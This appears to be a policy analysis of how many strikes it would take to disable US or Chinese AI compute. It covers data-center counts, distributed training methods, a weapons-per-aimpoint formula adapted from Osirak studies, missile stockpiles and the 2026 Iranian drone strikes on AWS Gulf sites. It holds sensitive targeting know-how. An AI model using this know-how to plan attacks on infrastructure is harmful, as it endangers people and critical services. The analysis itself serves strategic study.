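The largest known Chinese site may be in Zhengzhou, where a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips opened in the summer of 2026. Even if each chip matched an H100, which is unlikely, the cluster would be half the size of the thirteenth-largest American site. A campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia may become larger. Envision, a green technology company, opened it in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). That would be more power than any American campus had in late 2026. But Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips do only 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported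 ones, so 2 gigawatts of Chinese hardware would match 200 to 600 megawatts of imported hardware.

No public source gives the number of sites an attacker would have to disable to remove 90 percent of China's AI compute. We can estimate a rough minimum from the 52 large centers by assuming that every other site has 10,000 chips, the most a site can have without counting as large.

| Average chips at the 52 large centers | Speed of each chip (H100 = 1) | Share of China's AI compute at the 52 | Sites to disable for 90% |
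|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 | 80% | about 80 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 50% | about 155 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 25% | about 390 |

The averages are invented, and the official count may leave out some private clusters, which would lower the totals. Several centers may also share one zone, so there could be fewer separate places to hit. Still, the range overlaps heavily with the one for the United States, where an attacker might have to hit 170 to 490 sites to do the same thing. China has far less compute, but its sites are smaller, so an attacker might need to hit about as many.

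The two countries differ more in how much compute an attacker could disable with a few strikes. In June the seven largest American sites held perhaps a quarter of all American AI compute, including compute at unlisted sites. In the middle row of the table, an attacker would have to disable 26 centers of average size to remove a quarter of China's compute, or fewer if some centers are much larger than the rest.

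The Chinese list would also be much less certain. Chinese officials publish totals for provinces and cities, but rarely the number of chips at a site. Satellite images don't show whether a building's chips are imported or domestic, a difference that can change the estimate of its computing power three- to tenfold.

Who owns a data center often doesn't show who uses it, either. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and China's largest data center tenant, should have about 5.3 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and rents nearly all of it. Alibaba and Baidu also rent more than they own, while Huawei builds almost everything itself. An attacker who wanted to stop Huawei's AI work could start from a list of Huawei's buildings, but to stop ByteDance's it would need to know which halls the company rents and which of those hold AI chips.

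## Whether frontier training can be spread over many sites

If a training run has to fit on one campus, an attacker could stop a country's frontier training by disabling the few data centers large enough to host it, even if the country had hundreds of smaller ones. The small sites in these counts matter to frontier training only if a developer can use them together to train one model. Leading developers already train across a few large clusters connected by fast private links. Developers have so far trained only much smaller models across many small sites with ordinary internet connections.

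### What the sites have to exchange

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in hundreds of thousands or even millions of small steps. The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains. Every site has a complete copy of the model, and each step goes like this:

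1. Each site takes a share of the next batch of training text.
2. From that text it calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The list is as long as the model.
3. The sites send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same changes to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

No site can begin the next training step until the slowest site has finished the current one. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that exchanging data becomes harder as runs grow, even inside one campus, because more chips have to move more data per second.

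If two equal sites trained a trillion-parameter model together, each site's gradient would be 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at two bytes per parameter. A link running at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one external port on an NVIDIA server, would take 40 seconds to carry it. If the chips took five seconds to compute each step, they would be idle for 40 of every 45 seconds.

The owner can fix this by buying more links. A hundred of them would cut the exchange to 0.4 seconds. The other remedy is to exchange updates less often.

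### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed how to do this (the name stands for distributed low-communication training). All the sites start from the same model, and each trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. Then each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. If θ is the shared starting model and θ_m is the copy at site m, the sites compute the average difference across all M of them:

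Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

The groups of chips use this average to update the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates, and then resume training from the updated model. With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

In the hypothetical example, the saving looks like this:

| Exchange | Data each site sends | Time to send | Computing between exchanges | Share of time waiting |
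|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 terabytes | 40 seconds | 5 seconds | 89% |
| Every 100 steps | 2 terabytes | 40 seconds | 500 seconds | 7% |
| Every 100 steps, with each number cut to 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 10 seconds | 500 seconds | 2% |

Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips keep computing, which removes most of the remaining wait. The setup in the last row of the table would then need a steady 8 gigabits per second.

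Google's newest version also no longer has to wait for the slowest site. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a coordinating program merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. The paper reports calculations of the bandwidth eight data centers would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model while keeping their chips computing 95 percent of the time. Ordinary training would need 198 gigabits per second, and the new method would need 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers.

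Training this way can produce a slightly worse model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier research which found that a developer using eight groups of chips instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computing to get the same result. Google's 2026 tests found little difference. A 9-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. These results may not carry over to a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many.

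### A few campuses on private fiber

Large companies can afford enough fiber for sites to exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's study of the power problem tests this with a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites of 300 to 800 megawatts each, connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so each exchange sends about 1.1 petabits (1.1 million gigabits) over every link.

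With links of 6 petabits per second, sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The chips take about 4.8 seconds to compute each step, so even if they sat idle during the exchange, the run would take at most 5 percent longer, or five extra days on a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

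Such links would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable and, according to the research notes *Multicluster training*, 15 times the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft claims for the network between its AI data centers. Existing networks could carry the traffic if the sites exchanged updates less often. If they did so every 100 steps and spread the transfer over the whole interval, each link would carry about 2.4 terabits per second, though nobody knows how well a model of that size would train that way.

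Companies have trained commercial models across several sites but have mostly not disclosed the distances between them. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together. It also reports that NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

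Spending on fiber suggests that more such runs will follow. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. SemiAnalysis also forecast that Google would join campuses 15 to 50 miles apart into one gigawatt-scale cluster.

Still, companies would rather use one large campus when they can get enough power for it. Spreading a run over several sites requires more complicated software and adds links that can fail. A future training method might also need too much communication to work across sites. Epoch AI expects companies to spread their runs mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts, over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It sees little benefit in using a thousand or more small sites, "except perhaps for concealing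 them". If companies do as Epoch expects, an attacker would have to disable perhaps a few dozen sites.

Chinese developers may need to link sites for training sooner than U.S. developers, because China's data centers are smaller. Delays of under 20 milliseconds between the national hubs are no obstacle, since the delay in Epoch AI's hypothetical ring is longer. Cable capacity matters more, and the delay figures don't measure it.

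### Many small sites

Companies that pool chips from many owners have done the largest training runs over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest so far. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded contributors. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. To keep the exchange that short, they sent only the largest changes and stored each in two bits, which shrank the data more than 146-fold.

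| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight chips, over the internet | Chips computed 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, over the internet | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (Google, 2026) | 12 billion | Eight groups of chips in four US regions | About as fast as in one data center |

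*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's test used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

A high share of time spent computing doesn't guarantee a good model. Covenant-72B scored 67 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 66 percent for Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of similar size. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience model, which Nous Research trained over the internet on a similar amount of text, scored 24 percent in Lidin and colleagues' evaluation, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

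Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, and just under half the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. At full participation the run needed at least 160 chips, which would fit in three standard racks, so airstrikes would be a poor way to enforce a ceiling that low.

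Training runs over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would take five and a half years to catch up at those rates, and doubts that they will do so this decade. The main obstacle is getting enough chips. In late 2025 the largest active network trained at about one three-hundredth the speed of a frontier data center. Epoch AI is fairly confident that the training methods could work at frontier scale, though developers have yet to test many of them at that size or in combination.

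The paper's reasons for doubting the supply of chips apply to peacetime. Volunteers have trouble gathering chips, and companies that own large campuses have no need to train over the internet. A government that had lost its large campuses would have a strong reason to try training this way, and could requisition the chips. It would use ordinary commercial data centers, each holding thousands of chips or more, and could connect them with better links than volunteers have.

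No published run resembles this case, though it greatly affects the size of the strike needed. Suppose the government used 150 such sites, about the number of unlisted American sites estimated earlier. If the older finding holds and the need for computing grows by half with every eightfold increase in groups, training would take about 2.7 times as much computing as on one campus. The surviving chips would then do only as much training as a little over a third as many chips on one campus. If the sites exchanged data every 100 steps using 4-bit numbers, the trillion-parameter model would need about 16 gigabits per second at each site, because each link in a ring of many sites carries about twice as much data as a link between two sites.

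### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, is easier to spread over many sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, which a distant site can do with a copy of the model that is two to five updates out of date. The site receives new parameters from time to time and sends back text.

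In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way with over 800 groups of chips. According to Epoch AI, the chips that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. The company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. Training over many sites is therefore possible but not always more convenient.

If a frontier project had a million H100-equivalents and the same four-to-one ratio, only 200,000 of them would need to be close together, and the other 800,000 could be almost anywhere. An attacker who found the site that updates the model could interrupt the project with one strike, but the owner could move that work to another large site. Thirteen American sites had at least 200,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026.

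To keep the project from resuming, the attacker would have to disable all thirteen, or enough of the scattered sites to leave little data for the updates. Serving customers and running separate experiments also need little communication between sites. As these uses and reinforcement learning take up more of the computing, large campuses become less important, and the number of sites an attacker has to disable depends more on how the whole stock of chips is distributed.

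### When a site is lost during training

A developer can restart an interrupted run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and of the records that the training software needs to continue. A checkpoint takes up about three times as much space as the parameters alone. For the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, that is about 6 terabytes, which the 400-gigabit link could send to another site in two minutes. If the developer sends a checkpoint every hour, destroying the training site erases at most about an hour's work, though the developer still needs other chips to continue the run.

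Spreading a run over several sites can also make it much harder to destroy, because with data parallelism every site already holds a full copy of the model. But it can make ordinary training easier to interrupt. If 23 sites exchange updates after every step, losing any one of them stops the other 22 until the software regroups the remaining sites.

Google's decoupled method avoids the interruption. If a group of chips drops out, the others continue, and a returning group copies the current model from a healthy one while training goes on. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training with software that can drop faulty chips and continue. Douillard reports a wider gap, 88 against 27 percent,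 but the 27 percent is for ordinary training without such software.

These faults were random and the chips came back, whereas an attack could permanently remove several sites at once. But Google did test the loss of entire groups, and training continued, so losing a site should mainly slow the run.

If a training run has 100 days left at eight equal sites, destroying one site leaves seven-eighths of the computing power, so the remaining work takes about 114 days. Destroying five sites adds about 167 days, and destroying six adds 300. An attacker would therefore have to destroy six of the eight to cause the six-month delay that Delaney uses as his threshold.

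Even that estimate assumes the developer adds no chips. In another experiment, Google added groups of chips to its system partway through a run. The system has also trained on two generations of chips at once, so replacements need not match the chips that were lost. If the developer had two more sites of the same size in reserve, the attack on six would leave four running and delay the run by 100 days instead of 300.

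## How analysts turn a list of sites into a number of weapons

Destroying six of eight sites could take a few dozen weapons or several hundred, depending on how large the sites are and how many weapons get through. Military planners make such estimates with classified data, and academics have made rougher ones from public sources. The best-known academic example, *Osirak Redux* (Raas and Long, 2006), assessed whether Israel could destroy Iran's nuclear facilities from the air.

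### A worked example from Iran's nuclear program

The benchmark was Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was about to start operating. Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor with 16 unguided bombs, at least eight of which hit its dome. Iran was a harder target because it had spread its nuclear program over many sites across the country.

The estimate had five steps:

1. Shorten the list. Israel could not attack every site, so Raas and Long kept the three that mattered most for making bomb material. They left out a power reactor whose used fuel would go back to Russia.
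2. Measure the buildings, using photographs and commercial satellite images.
3. Decide what counts as destroyed, and how much of a building one bomb would damage that badly.
4. Add spare bombs for misses and duds. Nine bombs would have covered one of the plants, and Raas and Long allotted 12.
5. Work out how many aircraft must arrive, and so how many the defenders would have to stop.

The total came to 24 heavy bombs and 24 lighter ones for three sites, with 50 aircraft to carry and escort them.

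This total depended heavily on what counted as "destroyed". Covering nearly all of the biggest plant with a strong blast would have taken about 80 heavy bombs, but Raas and Long judged that 24 would ruin the delicate machines inside. An attacker would face a similar choice with data centers, since stopping a site from working probably takes fewer weapons than destroying all its chips.

The plan could tolerate many aircraft losses at some sites and almost none at others. To make it fail at the two sites above ground, the defenders would have had to shoot down about 40 percent of the attacking aircraft. The attack on the underground plant required 24 of the 25 larger aircraft if each carried one heavy bomb, so losing two to enemy fire or mechanical failure would have made the plan fail. Combat losses on that scale were plausible, since the United States lost one of 24 bombers in its 1986 raid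 on Libya.

In the final version, published in *International Security* a year later, Raas and Long (2007) concluded that Israel could attack with at least as much confidence as it had in 1981, and that the main limit on such attacks was knowing where the sites are. Long later put the odds of success, in Tablet's *Can They?*, at over 90 percent for the sites above ground and about 45 percent for the underground plant. The chance of succeeding at all three was therefore at most about 45 percent.

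A less optimistic article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, *Israel's Survival Instincts* (2008), said Israel had "substantial shortcomings" in its ability to threaten a nuclear program as large and dispersed as Iran's.

The list of three sites also proved incomplete when a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain, was revealed in 2009. Long calculated that attacking it would occupy all 25 of the larger aircraft, with a 35 to 90 percent chance that enough bombs would land in the right place. The range was wide because the result depended heavily on what he assumed about each bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, the 1991 bombing of Iraq missed significant parts of a nuclear program that the attackers also knew only in part, and international inspectors had to destroy the rest.

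In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer questions the benchmark itself. Drawing on Iraqi sources, she finds that the 1981 raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. If she is right, an attacker can destroy its target completely and still face a more dangerous opponent.

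### The formula

Raas and Long studied each building separately. A rough estimate for a whole country can use a simpler method. Suppose each weapon has a probability *p* of doing the required damage at its aimpoint, the spot a planner wants it to hit. The chance that one weapon fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent weapons all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a probability of success of at least P, the attacker needs

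n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The planner multiplies n by the number of aimpoints at each site, and then by the number of sites.

Suppose an invented country has 30 sites with six aimpoints each, or 180 aimpoints in all. The attacker wants a 90 percent chance of success at each aimpoint. If p is 0.6, the formula gives 2.5, so the attacker needs three weapons per aimpoint and 540 in total. If p is 0.3, the formula gives 6.5, so the attacker needs seven per aimpoint and 1,260 in total.

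The value of p is the product of several probabilities. If 90 percent of the weapons work, 80 percent of those get past the defenses and 83 percent of those do enough damage, p is about 0.6 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83). If better air defenses let only 40 percent through, p falls to about 0.3, and the attacker needs more than twice as many weapons even though the chips are in the same places.

A 90 percent chance of success at each aimpoint is also a modest goal. Three weapons at p = 0.6 give 94 percent (1 − 0.4³), but the chance of success at all six aimpoints of a site is then only 67 percent. A higher goal requires many more weapons.

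| What the attacker wants a 90% chance of | Weapons at p = 0.6 | Weapons at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at any given aimpoint | 540 (3 each) | 1,260 (7 each) |
| Success at all six aimpoints of any given site | 900 (5 each) | 2,160 (12 each) |
| Success at all 180 aimpoints | 1,620 (9 each) | 3,780 (21 each) |

The lower two rows matter only if a site keeps working until the attacker has hit all six aimpoints. If hitting three would stop it, the attacker needs far fewer weapons.

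The formula also treats weapon failures as independent, but a single cause can make many weapons fail together. Bad intelligence is the clearest example. If there is a 10 percent chance that a building on the list holds no AI chips, no number of weapons can raise the chance of destroying chips there above 90 percent.

An attacker with time can use fewer weapons by firing one at each aimpoint, seeing which targets survived, and firing again only at those. Over three rounds at p = 0.6, this takes about 281 weapons on average instead of 540, with the same 94 percent chance of success at each aimpoint. But the attacker has to judge from a distance whether a damaged building has stopped working, and the defender can use the time between rounds to move chips or bring in more air defenses.

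### The same halls at 100 sites

Suppose the invented country spreads the same computing over 100 sites instead of 30. If five of the six aimpoints at each original site were computing halls and the sixth was a shared support building, the country still has 150 halls after the move. It now needs a support building at each of the 100 sites, so the number of aimpoints rises from 180 to 250. The number of sites more than triples, but the attacker needs only 39 percent more weapons, for a total of 750 at p = 0.6 or 1,750 at p = 0.3. If all six aimpoints at each original site had been halls, the attacker would need no more weapons than before.

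Other work does grow with the number of sites, because the attacker must find each one, confirm what is inside, plan an approach, deal with any local defenses and check the damage afterwards. The attacker is also less likely to be right about every site when there are more of them.

An attacker that wants to remove only 90 percent of the compute can misidentify some sites and still succeed. If all sites are the same size and the attacker misidentifies 5 percent of them, about 5 percent of the compute survives on average, whether there are 30 sites or 100. Dispersal helps against this attacker mainly by making sites harder to identify, as Epoch AI's difficulty with sites under 100 megawatts suggests. If the attacker misidentified 15 percent of the sites, about 15 percent of the compute would survive on average even if every weapon worked.

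### Control of the air

These totals include only the weapons aimed at data centers. Ten of Raas and Long's 50 aircraft were there to fight off interceptors and suppress air defenses, and the force also needed tanker aircraft. An attacker facing a stronger defender might first have to fight a long campaign against radars, missile batteries and airfields.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how control of the air affects which weapons an attacker can use. According to *Last Rounds?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. In the first few days they relied heavily on missiles that ships and aircraft can fire from far away. As they destroyed Iran's air defenses, they switched mostly to guided bombs. A guided bomb with a 1,000-pound payload costs less than $100,000,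 while the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), a stealthy cruise missile with the same payload, costs $2.6 million. But aircraft have to fly over enemy territory to drop the bombs, as CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains.

American forces struck an average of over 330 targets a day in Iran. An attacker able to operate as freely could strike all 180 of the invented country's aimpoints in a day and return the next day to any that survived.

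### Stocks of long-range missiles

Without control of the air, an attacker depends on long-range missiles. The size of US missile stocks is classified, so CSIS estimates it from budget documents, subtracting the missiles that US forces fired in earlier campaigns and 5 percent for training and testing. The Jerusalem Post reported that people familiar with the Pentagon's data told CNN the estimates were close.

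The table covers three missiles for attacking ground targets. The prewar stocks are CSIS estimates reported in TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* and Small Wars Journal (2026). The deliveries and budget requests come from Ynet, and the recovery times come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

| Missile | Stock before the war | Used against Iran | Delivered in 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Recovery to prewar stock, as of May 2026 |
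|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk (fired from ships and submarines) | about 3,100 | over 1,000 | 207 | 785 | late 2030 |
| JASSM (fired from aircraft) | about 4,400 | over 1,100 | 484 | 821 | several months to a year |
| Precision Strike Missile (fired from the ground) | about 90 | 40 to 70 | not given | not given | a few months |

Tomahawks will take longest to replace because the Pentagon bought an average of only 86 a year over the past decade. The manufacturer hopes to make more than 1,000 a year, but missiles bought with the 2027 budget will not start arriving until March 2030. The figures for the Precision Strike Missile may be too optimistic, because Reuters reported in August that the Army had used "virtually all" of its long-range missiles, according to UA.News' *Pentagon Has No Plan to Address Munitions Shortage*.

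The shortage had not ended by November. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) found that a few types of munitions were critically short while President Trump considered resuming the war. *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026) reports that American forces used $24 billion of major munitions in seven weeks and that replacing them could take up to four years.

Subtracting wartime use leaves about 2,100 Tomahawks and 3,300 JASSMs, or 5,400 missiles in total, not counting new deliveries. The hypothetical strike of 540 missiles would use 10 percent of them, the strike of 1,260 would use about 23 percent, and the most demanding strike in the earlier table, with 3,780, would use 70 percent.

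A similar calculation for China starts from the earlier middle estimate of 155 sites for 90 percent of its AI compute. Most are small, so this example assumes an average of two aimpoints each, an invented figure. The attacker would need 930 missiles at p = 0.6 or 2,170 at p = 0.3. The higher number is about as many Tomahawks and JASSMs as American forces fired at Iran.

The United States therefore has enough missiles in total for such a strike. But an attack on China could start a war in which American forces needed the same missiles to hit ships, airfields and missile launchers, and analysts considered the stocks too small for that war even before the war with Iran. The missiles also have to be in the right place, and ships must return to port to reload. CSIS thinks the Tomahawks fired at Iran may have been nearly all of those available in the region.

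### Who can reach whom

China has few conventional weapons that can reach the continental United States from its own territory. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, lists one, the DF-27 ballistic missile. *China's DF-27 Missile Threatening Pacific Ships and the U.S. Homeland* (Erickson, 2025) calls China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The Pentagon estimates the DF-27's range at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the report mentions the missile only in a single chart, whereas the previous year's report discussed it in several passages.

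At that range, the DF-27 could not reach most of the known American compute. Ohio, Texas, Indiana and Tennessee, which held 57 percent of the listed capacity in June 2026, are all about 9,000 kilometers or more from the nearest Chinese territory. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon's report describes the American homeland as "increasingly vulnerable" to a Chinese arsenal that includes nuclear, naval, cyber and space forces as well as the DF-27.

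Even if a Chinese missile had enough range, the United States might not know that its warhead was non-nuclear. Delaney notes that China seemingly cannot avoid this problem with its older long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B. The DF-27 may not solve it either, because the Pentagon's previous report discussed that missile as a possible carrier of nuclear warheads. At the invented country's rate of six aimpoints per site and three weapons per aimpoint, China would need 126 missiles to attack the seven sites that held half of the known American compute in June. American leaders would have to decide how to respond before they knew what warheads the missiles carried.

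The United States has thousands of conventional missiles that it could bring within range of China's coast, but the interior is harder to reach. CSIS puts the ranges of the Tomahawk and the extended-range JASSM at 500 to 1,000 miles (about 800 to 1,600 kilometers). Some of China's western computing hubs are about 1,000 kilometers from the sea. To strike those hubs, ships would have to come within range of China's anti-ship missiles, or aircraft would have to enter defended airspace before launching. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a CSIS warning that the Iran war has strained the stocks needed for a conflict with China.

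Guided bombs are plentiful, but American aircraft could use them over inland China only after destroying much of China's air defense, as they did in Iran. CSIS describes China's air defenses as strong and its supply of long-range missiles as large. An American attack on the western hubs might therefore begin with strikes on radars, missile batteries and airfields, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe that the United States intended to destroy only data centers.

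## What the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers showed

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third AWS site in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. DefenseScoop reported that several analysts thought the attacks caused the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a giant cloud data center run by an American company. The three sites were general cloud data centers, not AI campuses, but their halls, power supply and cooling are similar enough to those of AI campuses to make the comparison useful.

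### The first strikes

In its first notice, AWS blamed unspecified "objects" for sparks and a fire, 404 Media reported. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, the company confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) cites an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. According to the document, a direct hit on one Dubai site caused "significant structural damage", put 14 server racks out of service and affected five more. Water got into the building and the cooling failed. The document describes the hit on a second Dubai site as indirect, with a smaller fire, whereas AWS said publicly that drones had "directly struck" both Emirati sites.

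Nineteen racks are very few compared with the about 6,300 that a one-gigawatt AI campus could hold. If the count is right, the loss of power and cooling stopped far more equipment than the explosion did. But the count may be early and incomplete, since AWS later gave up on recovering data from an entire zone.

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. A region is supposed to keep working if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the Emirati region's three zones offline at once, and one zone in Bahrain lost power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, AWS's main computing, storage and database services failed, as did the services of many businesses that relied on them. The ride-hailing company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay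 and Alaan, and three large Emirati banks all reported disruptions.

Separate zones protect well against accidents, because a generator failure at one site doesn't make a failure at the next more likely. They protect less well against an attacker, who can hit several zones on the same night. AWS also has to keep its zones fairly close together, typically within about 100 kilometers, so an attacker who can reach one can usually reach the others.

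### Customers recovered faster than the sites

AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On March 3 the company then reported progress at the Emirati sites, according to Fortune (2026), but at the end of April it still expected repairs to take several more months. By then a second zone in AWS's Bahrain region had failed, which took the whole region offline.

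AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including one that the March strikes had not taken offline. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to survive, according to a company notice reported in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

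By then, AWS had restored only five of more than 130 services in the Emirates and five of more than 140 in Bahrain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*. ABNA, an Iranian outlet, also claims that all three Bahrain data centers were destroyed. AWS said only that it could not restore access to what customers had stored there. As of late October, neither region had fully recovered, and AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

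Most customers needed far less time. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. The delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa also recovered within days, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website went down. Its staff moved the site to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand. In Bahrain, AWS urged customers to leave in March, and most did so before the second zone failed. Those who stayed and had no copies elsewhere lost their data.

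Gulf states require companies by law to keep sensitive data inside their borders, which can make it hard to move the data abroad in a crisis, as Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* explains.

The length of the outage is a poor guide to how long such repairs would take in peacetime. Crews had to fix the structure, dry out the halls, replace electrical and cooling equipment and get official permission to enter, all while the attacks went on. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the end of April, which made heavy parts slower and more expensive to ship. AWS also had little reason to install new servers where Iran might hit them again, though it has not said that this contributed to the delay.

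### Other attacks and Iranian claims

Some of the later attacks are well documented, but the only evidence for others is a statement by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which claimed responsibility for the March 1 strikes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two AWS sites in the Emirates and damage a third in Bahrain | AWS confirmed it |
| March 11 | A strike hits a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran | Published reports |
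| March 24 | Drone activity affects the AWS region in Bahrain again | AWS again told customers to move |
| April 1 | Fire at a Bahrain site linked to AWS | An unnamed source told the Financial Times |
| April | A second zone fails and the Bahrain region goes offline | AWS confirmed it |
| April | A strike on a data center linked to Oracle in Dubai | Guards' claim |
| July 21 | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's central data site in Bahrain | Guards' claim |

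CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the Bank Sepah strike without naming the attacker. The data center held salary records for the Guards and the regular army. The strike disrupted their pay and, at least temporarily, shut down the bank's online services. A data center can therefore be worth attacking for the records it holds, even if its computing power matters little.

The Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because AWS runs work for the American military there, which could affect whether the strike was lawful. AWS declined to comment. But the drone missed the building, and according to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site. The Guards might therefore have come up with their reason after the strike.

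The evidence for the Oracle claim is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* attributes it to the Guards and offers no confirmation from Oracle. The same article reports the July missile strike in Bahrain as fact, and ABNA says that satellite images confirm it. But *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody could independently verify the strike at the time. A new outage would have been good evidence, but the region had been offline since April.

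Iran has also threatened many more sites than it is known to have hit. On March 11 a news outlet affiliated with the Guards listed as targets 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates that belonged to AWS, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, NVIDIA and Oracle. Later that month the Guards published a list of 18 companies, including G42, the Emirati company building the Stargate campus for OpenAI. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the campus, with a map that supposedly showed its location. These threats are weak evidence of what Iran could destroy, though they do indicate what it wanted companies and their host countries to fear.

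### How far the lessons apply to AI campuses

A few cheap weapons can shut down an unprotected commercial data center for a long time. Delo identifies the weapons as Shahed-type drones, which are usually estimated to cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a small fraction of the price of a JASSM cruise missile. The strikes also support Raas and Long's judgment that an attacker can shut down a delicate facility without leveling it.

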